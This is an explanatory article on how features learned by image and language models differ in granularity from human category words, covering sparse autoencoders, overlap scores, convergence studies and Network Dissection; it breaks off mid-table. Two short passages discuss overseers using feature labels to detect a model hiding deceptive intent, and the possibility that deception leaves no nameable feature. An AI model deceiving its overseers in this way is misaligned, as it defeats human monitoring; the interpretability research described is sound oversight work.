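# Granularity mismatch between the features models learn and human category words

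## Features, category words and how the two can differ

Granularity mismatch is a difference between how a neural network divides up its inputs and how human words divide them. A network such as an image classifier or a language model represents properties of its input internally, and researchers call these properties features. They describe features with category words such as "dog", "animal" or "deception". A description is accurate only to the extent that the feature and the word cover the same cases. A feature labelled "dog" may respond only to terriers, to every furry animal, or to some grouping that English has no word for. How often each of these happens is an empirical question, and stating it precisely requires terms from the study of network internals and the psychology of categories, two fields that seldom interact.

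### Activations, neurons and directions

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activation, from the output of the layer before it. A neuron is one position in this list, and it fires when its number rises above zero or another threshold that a researcher picks. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, with one axis for each neuron. Researchers can measure an activation along any direction in this space, as well as along the axes. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as 0.8 of one and 0.6 of another. The activation's strength in that direction is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its weight in the mixture.

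The definition of a feature is less settled. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three options. It rejects "any function of the input" as too broad, because that would include arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. It rejects "any property that humans understand" as too narrow, because AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, may well rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised. It leans towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular. Rejecting the second definition matters here because if features had to be understandable to humans, none could lack a human description. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), likewise defines concepts without requiring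 that they have a natural human description, and adds that researchers have mostly studied the ones that people readily understand.

Some features have a neuron to themselves, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) mention a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also found one in their own small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

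The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting those directions be almost perpendicular. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap slightly, an active feature also produces a little activity along the directions of others, which is called interference. If features are sparse, meaning that each is present in few inputs, two that overlap rarely occur together, so there is little interference. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two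 pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

Barez and colleagues point out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition, as an example from Bricken and colleagues shows. In it, a single on-off neuron has to help predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and four equally common features each call for a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favours a neuron that fires for two features. This is not superposition, because the two features do not have directions of their own.

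### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions spread over many neurons, somebody has to find the directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Write x for the activation. The encoder computes

z = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the result:

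x̂ = Vz + c

Here W and V are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z gives the strength of one latent, which is the name for an entry in the dictionary, and the matching column of V is that latent's direction. The dictionary usually has many more latents than the layer has neurons. The one that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 latents for 512 neurons. Training adjusts W, V, b and c so as to minimise, on average over a great many activations,

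‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared distance on the left penalises bad reconstruction. The sum on the right is the sparsity term, which penalises latent activity in proportion to its size, so that most latents are exactly zero on any one input. The number λ sets how much reconstruction error the researcher will accept for a given gain in sparsity. The columns of V have a fixed length of one because otherwise training could reduce the sparsity term by shrinking z and lengthening V to compensate, without making z any sparser.

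This objective does not include human words. A latent is the tool's estimate of a feature, and the researcher's choice of λ and dictionary size affects how fine-grained the estimates are. A larger dictionary may split one latent into several narrower ones, and a specific latent may absorb cases that we would expect a more general one to cover.

### The level that people prefer

Many category words form taxonomies, in which every terrier is a dog and every dog is an animal, but speakers do not use the levels equally. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) called the favoured one the basic level, which they defined as the most inclusive level at which the members of a category still share many attributes. When they asked students to list attributes, the number shared rose sharply from general words to basic-level words, and only slightly from there to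 finer ones. The lists for "furniture" shared 3 attributes, those for "table", "lamp" and "chair" shared 9 on average, and those for finer kinds such as "kitchen chair" shared 10.3.

People also usually name objects at the basic level. Shown pictures of objects from nine taxonomies, students gave a basic-level name in 1,595 of 1,618 answers, although in a follow-up test people from the same pool mostly knew the other names too. Some students had a packet of pictures that only the finer names could tell apart, and they still wrote the basic name in 530 of 540 cases. For trees, fish and birds, the basic level was one step higher than the experimenters expected, at "bird" rather than "sparrow".

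In *Object Categories and Expertise*, Tanaka and Taylor (1991) tested how a dozen dog experts and a dozen bird experts named dogs and birds. Outside their own field, the experts used the basic name, such as "dog" or "bird", in 76% of trials and a finer one in 21%. Within their field, the bird experts used the finer name 74% of the time and the dog experts 40%. The level people favour therefore depends partly on who is speaking. A breeder and a passer-by may divide up dogs differently, even before either's categories are compared with a network's features.

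Models trained on human text also tend to use basic-level words. This matters for feature labels because models write many of them. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, had the language model Claude 2 write explanations of their latents. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) asked two models to describe 28,250 images in minimal words. One model used the basic-level word in 60% of its answers and the other in 52%. When the prompt told them to answer as experts, the figures fell to 54% and 49%. The students' preference was far stronger, though some of the gap may come from the scoring, which looked for the dataset's own word and would probably have missed a synonym.

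### Five relations between a feature and a word

A word's extension is the set of cases it applies to, and a feature's extension is the set of cases on which it fires. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) build their theory on this parallel in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They treat both words and features as sets of inputs, which makes the mismatch between them measurable.

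A feature matches a word when its set is the same or nearly the same as the word's extension. It is narrower than the word when its set covers only part of the extension and nothing outside it, and broader when its set contains the whole extension and more. It is cross-cutting when its set covers only part of the word's extension and also part of another word's. It is unnamed when no word in the vocabulary has an extension close to its set.

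Suppose a collection of 10,000 images includes 500 of dogs, and consider four features of an image model. Feature A fires on 480 of the dogs and on 20 other images, so it nearly matches "dog". Feature B fires on 55 terriers and nothing else, so it is narrower than "dog". Feature C fires on all 500 dogs and on 1,000 other furry animals, so it is broader. Feature D fires on 250 dogs on grass and 250 sheep on grass, so it covers part of "dog" and part of "sheep".

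These verdicts hold only relative to the word "dog". If the 55 terriers are all the terriers in the collection, B matches "terrier" perfectly, and C may do the same for "furry animal". In both cases, choosing a better word would remove the mismatch. "Dogs and sheep on grass" describes D exactly, but that phrase was made up for this case. If nothing shorter fits, D is unnamed as well as cross-cutting, unless a phrase that long counts as a word. Someone who overlooked the grass might also call D polysemantic, seeing it as a feature for dogs that fires for sheep for no apparent reason. Zhang and colleagues conclude more generally that polysemanticity is relative to the human vocabulary.

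### Precision, recall and intersection over union

Three scores put numbers on the overlap. Let F be the set of cases on which the feature fires and K the extension of the word, with vertical bars for the size of a set:

precision = |F ∩ K| / |F|

recall = |F ∩ K| / |K|

IoU = |F ∩ K| / |F ∪ K|

Precision is the share of the feature's firings to which the word applies. Recall is the share of the word's cases on which the feature fires. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of cases where the feature fires and the word applies, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. For D, 250 dog images meet both conditions and 500 + 500 − 250 = 750 images meet at least one, so the IoU is 0.33.

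| Feature | Fires on | Relation to "dog" | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 dogs, 20 other images | match | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| B | 55 terriers | narrower | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| C | 500 dogs, 1,000 other furry animals | broader | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| D | 250 dogs on grass, 250 sheep on grass | cross-cutting | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

C and D have the same IoU but would mislead a user in different ways. Someone who relies on C to find dogs will never miss one but will get two false alarms for every dog. With D, they will miss half the dogs, and half the images it flags will be sheep. Precision and recall together distinguish C from D, but somebody has to look at the images to find out what D's other firings have in common, because all three scores would be the same if 250 random images replaced the sheep.

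Papers do not all define precision and recall the same way. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires, so its recall is precision as defined above, and vice versa. It gives the example of a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. By the definitions used here, the label "animal" has perfect precision because everything that activates the neuron is an animal, and "dog" has perfect recall because every dog activates it. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1. The paper also tests 18 scores by randomly removing correct labels or adding wrong ones and checking whether the score drops noticeably. Five scores, including IoU, pass.

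Their analysis also exposes a weakness in what may be the most common check on a label, which is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the label fits. This check measures only precision, so feature B passes it perfectly under the label "dog". The preference for basic-level names could plausibly lead to this wrong label. The person or model writing it sees terriers and says "dog", and the check cannot catch the error because every terrier is a dog.

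All three scores depend on the threshold for firing. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their training text. Of the tokens on which the latent was active at all, 81% were Arabic. The share was 25% among its faintest firings and 98% among its strong ones. Raising the threshold therefore makes the latent a more precise fit for "Arabic script", but it can only lower recall. Recall was already imperfect, because the latent missed some instances of the prefix "al-", on which a different Arabic latent fired.

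Whether a feature appears to match a word also depends on the test cases, since the two may coincide on 10,000 images and differ on the next 10,000. Zhang and colleagues found this in 36 SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, using simple human categories such as "begins with b". For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5% of these latents matched their letter, and most were broader. The one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", as if its category were closer to "b near the start". A written rule for this latent had an F1 of 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary (F1 combines precision and recall). Because the 70% requirement excludes most narrow latents, the experiment is better evidence that exact matches are rare than that broad latents outnumber narrow ones.

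### Four kinds of worded reading

A worded reading is any text that someone offers as an account of a model's internal state, and there are four kinds. A feature label is a word or phrase that a person or a model attaches to a feature after studying the inputs that activate it, and the same label applies every time the feature fires. A list of words comes from a method that translates an internal state into tokens from the model's vocabulary. The Jacobian lens, for example, lists the tokens that the state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. A free-text description consists of whole sentences that a trained model writes about a single activation. In a natural language autoencoder, for example, another model then tries to rebuild the activation from the text. The model's own statement is its answer to a question about its internal state.

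Overseers use readings in words because a model's outputs may hide an intent such as deception, and a person can act on a sentence far more easily than on several thousand numbers. As in the dog example, an alarm labelled "deception" would miss most deception if the feature behind it were like B, and would go off mostly for other things if the feature were like C.

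## Theoretical arguments for and against a match with human words

People and neural networks both have to simplify the world, and there are theoretical reasons to expect them to do it in similar ways. If these reasons are sound, a feature that covers the same cases as "dog" is the normal outcome, and a mismatch needs explaining. The opposing arguments are based on what words are for and how networks compute.

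### Natural abstractions

The most general argument for a match comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Most of the detail in one part of the world doesn't affect what happens far away, and the detail that does can often be summarized briefly. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of minds and machines will arrive at roughly the same ones.

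*Abstractions as Redundant Information* illustrates the idea with a turning gear. Each piece of metal rattles in its own way, but all of them share the gear's overall rotation. Let X be the motion of one tooth, Y the motion of a tooth on the far side, and R the rotation. X helps to predict Y only because it gives away R. Once we know R, the two are independent:

P(X, Y | R) = P(X | R) · P(Y | R)

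The rotation is also redundant, since we could work it out from many parts of the gear. Any person or network that has to predict the gear's effects from a distance needs the rotation and can ignore the rattling.

The natural abstraction hypothesis leaves open how finely a learner will divide things up. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth accepts that people who never see snow will have no concept of it and that others may distinguish many kinds. He claims only that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people cannot have concepts of snow that are different but arbitrarily close. That would explain how we can learn a word from a few examples. But a model with seventeen features where English has the single word "snow" would still fit the hypothesis.

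One commenter argues that a concept is natural only if it depends mostly on the thing itself and not on the history of the people using it. "Tree" plausibly meets this test. "Justice" does so less clearly, because it probably owes a lot to human social instincts. "Deception" may be somewhere in between, because whether a bluff or a white lie counts depends partly on convention. A match with human words also requires useful abstractions to be close to unique. Another commenter distinguishes usefulness from uniqueness and doubts that useful abstractions are unique, because rival schools of scientists describe the same phenomena differently.

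*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of the research programme, also questions its progress, since there had been no major empirical test almost two years after Wentworth announced the project. The closest thing to such a test has come from separate research that compares trained networks with each other.

### Convergence between models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. It gives three reasons. The more tasks a network must do, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

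Their measure takes each input in turn and lists its k nearest neighbours according to each of two models. If A(i) and B(i) are the two lists for input i, the score over n inputs is

s = (1/n) · Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

A score of 1 means the lists are always identical. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Huh and colleagues then compared image models with language models, giving the image models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models were more similar to the image models, but the highest score was only 0.16. With k set to 10, that is fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten, though chance would give only about 0.1 shared neighbours. The paper leaves open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or major differences.

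*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) questions the trend as well as the score, and identifies two ways for similarity to rise without real convergence. First, centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common score that compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, is positive even for unrelated representations and grows with the width of the layers. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deep models because they have more layers to try. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions and counting only the similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between shared neighbours and ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that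 models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of this. They show that applying the correction to a best-of-all-layers score can itself remove the trend in CKA. When they fixed the layers in advance, the corrected score still tended to rise with the size of the language model, so they regard convergence in the overall arrangement as an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with CKA. It reports a score of 0.864 between language models with random weights, against 0.612 between trained ones. A good deal of the similarity therefore comes from the shared architecture rather than from training.

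The level of detail matters more for our question, and the most useful test of it is in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026). They still compared each item's ten nearest neighbours, but drew them from a larger collection. For one image model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a larger collection, the image model's nearest neighbour for a car might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the scale of the test, since the ten nearest items in a larger collection are much closer. But pairs of image models and pairs of language models stayed far more similar on the same enlarged collections, so scale cannot be the whole explanation. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items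 instead of the nearest ten, the score between image and language models was also stable.

Comparing two models by each picture's nearest one per cent of neighbours is a coarse test. If dogs appear in one Wikipedia picture in 500, a collection of 1,024 contains about two dog pictures, so most of the ten nearest neighbours of a dog picture must show something else. The two models could agree on those neighbours because both group animals together, even if neither has a category that matches "dog".

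Koepke and colleagues argue that image and language models share broad categories but arrange things differently within them. Their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, support this less clearly than the falling scores do, because the gap between image and language models, relative to the agreement between two image models, is about as wide between classes as within them. For the order of similarities within a class, agreement between image and language models was 77–85% of the agreement between two image models. For similarities between class averages, it was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models.

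### From other models to people

Even if models converged completely, they could share categories that no human word names. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but sees no consensus on what the models are converging to. Alignment scores are also based on distances between inputs. They do not determine which directions are features or how strongly each must respond to count as firing, and those choices decide whether a feature covers only terriers or all dogs.

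Direct comparisons with people provide mixed evidence. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) finds that dimensions that recur across image models are good predictors of human similarity judgements and of activity in a part of the macaque brain that responds to objects. This is the best evidence that the dimensions models share with each other are also shared with people. But a set of dimensions can together predict human judgements even if no single dimension corresponds to a word.

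*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) examines the dimensions along which a network trained to classify photographs represents objects. Many were interpretable, but people relied mainly on what objects are and the network mainly on how they look. A visual dimension could easily produce a feature that cuts across human categories, such as one that fires on anything round and shiny. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) finds that image models do not capture all the levels of human categories, from fine to coarse, and that training them on human judgements brings them closer.

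### Learning from human text

Some of the convergence may come from shared training material, since today's models learn from photographs, text and code that people made. That makes the convergence weaker evidence for categories that any learner would find. But for language models, training on human text is a separate reason to expect a match with human words, because a model that has to predict when "dog" comes next has to keep track of what English speakers call a dog. A commenter on Wentworth's post makes the same point about image models that learn from captions.

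*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) offers a formal version. It assumes that hidden variables generate text, each of them an attribute that people can interpret, such as tense, sentiment or topic. Under this assumption, training on next-token prediction gives a representation that is approximately a linear mixture of terms of the form

log P(concept | context)

with one set of terms for each concept. The representation therefore contains the human concepts, in a form that a suitable linear method could separate. However, the assumption does much of the work. If some of what generates text is not interpretable to people, the same reasoning would put that into the representation too.

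A model can also use a word correctly without having a feature that matches it. Suppose a model has one feature for terriers, one for hounds and one for every other kind of dog, and each makes the token "dog" more likely. Together they let the model use "dog" correctly, although each is narrower than the word. Learning from text constrains what the features do together much more than what each does individually.

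### What words are for

A language with one word covering all colours would be easy to learn but useless for telling someone which paint to buy, while one with a word for every shade would be precise but impossible to remember. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) reviews models in which vocabularies are a compromise between these extremes. Researchers measure how complex a system of words is and how much information a listener loses, then look for the systems that do best for a given balance between the two. They have applied this approach to colour words, tense and words such as "this" and "that".

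A language model also compresses. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes its training as lossy compression that keeps information useful for the training objective and gradually discards the rest. But that objective is to predict the next token, and features that help with this need not be easy to pronounce, teach or remember. A model can have a separate feature for Korean text inside HTML if such text is common enough, whereas few speakers would bother to learn a word for it. The difference in purpose matters because, as one of Wentworth's commenters observes, the best way to compress something depends on what it is for if the compression is lossy, though not if it is lossless.

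In theory, a model's features could be narrower or broader than human words. A model has room for many more features than most people have words, which suggests narrower features, and the sparsity term in an SAE can also make its latents narrower. But a model may not learn a separate feature for a distinction that matters to people and rarely affects the next token, in which case the nearest feature would be broader than the word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim have concluded that people need new words for what models represent.

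### Comparing human categories with model clusters

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tried to measure this difference in compression. Their human data come from three classic studies of the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture, fruit and bird. Participants had rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers took the vectors that more than 40 language models use for the same items and grouped them with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts nearby points into the same cluster.

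They then scored each way of grouping n items with an objective adapted from rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression:

L = I(X; C) + β · D

I(X; C) is the complexity, the number of bits of information that an item's cluster provides about the item's identity. With n items in total and n_c items in cluster c, it equals log₂ n − (1/n) · Σ n_c log₂ n_c. D is the distortion, the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster. The weight β was 1 in the main comparison, and a lower L is better.

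Suppose a model places four items along a line, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, chair at 5 and table at 6. If each item is its own cluster, the complexity is 2 bits and the distortion is zero, so L is 2. A single cluster for all four has zero complexity but a distortion of 6.5, so L is 6.5. Grouping the two birds together and the two pieces of furniture together has a complexity of 1 bit and a distortion of 0.25, which gives the lowest L, 1.25.

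The models' clusters consistently had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues take this to mean that language models compress aggressively while people keep richer and less efficient categories. I(X; C) and D do not really support such a strong conclusion, because D uses distances in the model's own space and k-means minimises exactly those distances. In the example, grouping robin with chair and sparrow with table would score 7.25, however useful that grouping was to someone. Human categories were likely to have a higher L even if the models represented them very well alongside other things.

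Shani and colleagues found that the models' clusters partly matched human categories, but their vectors mostly reflected typicality only weakly. They compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The average was about 0.55 at each model's best layer. They also tested whether the vectors of items people rated as more typical were closer to the vector for the category's name. The correlation with human ratings was below 0.2 for most models, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013.

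Both results need some care. The main text reports an average agreement of about 0.45 for the vectors at the models' input, but no individual model in the appendix scores above 0.29, and these figures are hard to reconcile. The typicality test relies on a single distance measure, and a model could represent typicality along a direction that barely affects that distance. Still, if the weak correlation holds up, it matters when we raise a feature's firing threshold. A feature that matched human typicality judgments would stop firing for penguins before robins, whereas a model's feature might stop firing for some other set of birds first. The agreement on categories is again at a coarse level, since "furniture" and "fruit" are broader than basic-level categories.

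### Computation without nameable features

All the arguments so far assume that a network's computation consists of features, and concern only whether those features match our words. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned this assumption in 2024. He disputes what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, the claim that everything a network represents is a direction in activation space and that each direction has one meaning a person could understand. If this were true, a long enough list of labelled features would describe the whole computation, and overseers could check the list for anything dangerous. Smith accepts the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions.

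He first questions the idea of a single meaning. It is not obvious whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds, or whether "greyhound" is simpler, so there may be no correct list of concepts for a network to match. Some features may also have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions, but the count is not a property of anything in the input or output. A network could have features like this, and someone who looked only at the inputs that activate them would struggle to find a word for them.

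Smith also gives an example from his own work with small language models. In sentences where a verb has to agree with an earlier noun, some SAE latents seemed to track whether the noun was singular or plural, but the inputs that activated these latents most strongly suggested something more specific. A label based on those inputs would have been too narrow to describe what the latents did in these sentences.

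The most far-reaching argument is that a system can have knowledge without storing it anywhere in particular. Smith takes it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. A chess player might look up a rule about how knights move, but something then has to apply the rule, and if that always required another rule, the process would never end. At some point the system must act correctly without consulting a rule. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may rank one move above another because it does better in a search through many possible continuations. The ranking can be read off at the end of the search, but no internal variable need represent the reason for it.

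This shows that a list of features could be incomplete, but it does not establish how incomplete such lists are in practice. AlphaZero's search is also a separate procedure that its designers wrote, and Smith says he would be surprised to find a literal tree search in the weights of a language model. In the comments, one reader notes that existing methods may be unable to distinguish a network that does not use features from one whose features make no sense to people. Smith replies that finding a structure that has a clear function but does not fit the hypothesis would be evidence against the hypothesis, and he cites evidence that some features need more than one dimension. He later wrote that he should have been more confident, and he now thinks the regress rules out any version in which every feature has a single meaning. He still thinks SAEs are useful for exploration.

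The most serious possibility for an overseer is that a model's goals are tacit, which one commenter on the essay thought likely. Smith compares this to animals, which behave in many ways as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, even though nothing in them represents that aim. If a model's deception similarly came from many separate habits, the model might have no feature for "deception" at any granularity.

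## Matching image-model neurons to labelled vocabularies

Theory gives reasons to expect both matches and mismatches between features and words, so researchers have to count them. Image models are the easiest place to start, because people can mark where a dog is in a photograph and then check whether a neuron fires there. Bau, Zhou and colleagues did this in *Network Dissection* (2017) for several networks and more than a thousand words, and much later work builds on their method.

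### How Network Dissection assigns a word

The networks are convolutional, so each neuron is a small filter that the network applies at every position in an image. Its output for an image is a coarse map of where it fires and how strongly. The words come from Broden, a collection of labelled photographs that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. Its 1,197 words cover colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "black", "leg" and "cat".

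The method first sets a threshold for each neuron that only 0.5% of its activations across the collection exceed. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the photograph and marks the pixels above the threshold. Next it computes the intersection over union (IoU) between the marked pixels and the pixels labelled with each word, over all relevant images. The neuron gets the word with the highest IoU, and counts as a detector for that word if the IoU is above 0.04.

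An IoU of 0.04 is a low bar, because a neuron and a word that cover equally many pixels reach it when they share less than 8% of them. But low scores are partly due to the coarse maps, which can trace an object's outline poorly even when the neuron detects the object well. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron whose IoU with "airplane" was only 0.09. When the researchers used it to decide whether a whole photograph showed an airplane, its balanced accuracy was 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

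The fixed threshold also favours words that cover close to 0.5% of the pixels, the share that every neuron marks. A neuron's IoU with a word that covers a larger share q cannot exceed 0.005/q. For a colour that covers more than an eighth of all pixels, this limit is below the 0.04 needed to pass the test. A neuron that fired only on that colour would therefore fail, and might get the name of something rarer instead.

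With 1,197 words to choose from, some matches will be accidental. Bau and colleagues tested for this by replacing the 256 neurons of one layer with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen so that no information was lost. The number of distinct words with a detector fell by 80%, so the words fit this network's neurons much better than they fit random mixtures, although some words still matched the mixtures.

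### From colours to objects

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) break the results down by layer for AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. For this comparison, people wrote short descriptions of each neuron after seeing the image patches that activated it most, and other people judged whether the descriptions were valid. The table counts the neurons whose descriptions passed.

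| Layer | Neurons | Valid description | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Of the 57 describable neurons in the first layer, 55 respond to colours or textures, compared with only 35 of 194 in the last layer, where most of the others respond to objects. The share of neurons with a valid description also rises, from 59% to 76%. These figures probably overstate the match with words, because the validity check measures only precision.

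The automatic method shows a similar trend in VGG-16, a deeper network that the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues examined with a larger vocabulary. Neurons in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the figures were 28, 25, 9 and 8. These figures count distinct words rather than neurons, because several of the last layer's 512 neurons often share a word.

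The network also relies on these neurons. The four that mattered most for recognising ski resorts were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. With those four switched off, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With the 20 most important neurons switched off, it fell to 53.5%, close to chance. Neurons important for many kinds of scene tended to match words better than those important for one or none. That makes sense if words, too, mostly name things that turn up in many situations.

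A network with a different task can divide the same kind of scene more finely. Bau and colleagues applied the method to a network that generates pictures of kitchens. In the layer with the most matches, they found 41 neurons for parts of objects and only 19 for whole objects. One neuron matched "window" but was narrower than that label on some images, where the network drew windows without it.

### Textures, below the level of objects

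Texture detectors are the clearest examples in these studies of features at a lower level than object words. A chequered pattern can appear on a tablecloth, a floor or the front of an office block. A neuron that detects this pattern covers only part of each of these categories, so it cuts across object words, although it may match the word "chequered" perfectly.

Human and automatic labels sometimes described the same neuron at different levels. For one neuron in AlexNet's fourth layer, people wrote "windows" and the method produced "chequered". For another, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the method produced "crosswalk". Neither people nor the method consistently favoured objects or textures. A few strongly activating images may not show which label is right, since a grid of windows is also a chequered pattern. A chessboard could help separate the two, because a neuron that detects chequered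 patterns should respond to it and one that detects windows should not.

Raters also accepted the method's labels for texture neurons less often than descriptions written by people. Depending on the layer, they accepted 26% to 58% of the labels and 68% to 96% of the descriptions. One likely reason is that Broden has 584 object words and only 47 texture words. Most of the textures were easy enough to describe, but the right description was often not on Broden's list.

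Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors and few object detectors. Their training tasks included putting video frames in order and adding colour to grey photographs. Bau and colleagues suggest that neurons come to represent whatever the task requires, and recognising textures may be enough to colour a photograph. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, because its input was always grey.

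Other neurons fit no single word on the list. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, one neuron fired on both horses and dogs, and another on both jets and white ellipsoids. "Dog" is too narrow for the first neuron, and "animal" is probably too broad.

### Formulas instead of single words

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described each neuron with a logical formula instead of a single word. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes, using 1,105 words from the Broden dataset. A formula joins words with AND, OR and NOT, so "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers every pixel labelled water or river but not labelled blue.

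There are far too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. It first scores each word on its own and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then combines each of these with every other word, using each operation, and keeps the ten best new formulas. With 1,105 words and three ways to attach one, each step has about 33,000 candidates. The search repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length, which was ten words in the main analysis.

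One of their neurons responds to fields of plants. Its best single word is "vineyard", with an IoU of 0.057. To see how a formula improves on this, suppose that the neuron fires on 1,000 pixels and that vineyards cover 480, of which 80 are among the 1,000. (The pixel counts are invented, but they reproduce the published scores.) Then

IoU = 80 / (1,000 + 480 − 80) = 0.057

Now suppose that orchards and corn fields cover another 300 pixels, and that the neuron fires on 120 of these. For "vineyard OR orchard OR corn field", we get

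IoU = 200 / (1,000 + 780 − 200) = 0.127

The score more than doubles because the two new words add many pixels where the neuron fires and few where it doesn't. Allowing ten words raises the score only to 0.133, mainly by excluding hedges. The short formula amounts to "fields of crops", which shows that "vineyard" was too narrow.

Across all the neurons, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one word to 0.099 with ten, an increase of 68%, and rose little after that. Some of the corrections were large. Network Dissection labelled one neuron "bullring", but the neuron's formula listed baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and other sports grounds, and excluded football fields. The formula raised the neuron's IoU from 0.05 to 0.17. The average of 0.099 is still low, and Mu and Andreas acknowledge that much of the neurons' behaviour remains unexplained. They suggest that noise, or concepts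 missing from Broden, may be responsible.

They then looked through a random sample of 128 neurons and their ten-word formulas, and judged that 88 (69%) responded to a meaningful combination of things. The other 40 (31%) fired for at least some things that seemed unrelated.

| Judgement | Neurons | Share of 128 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, and the words belong together | 50 | 39% | towers; bathrooms |
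| Coherent to look at, but the words seem unrelated | 28 | 22% | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
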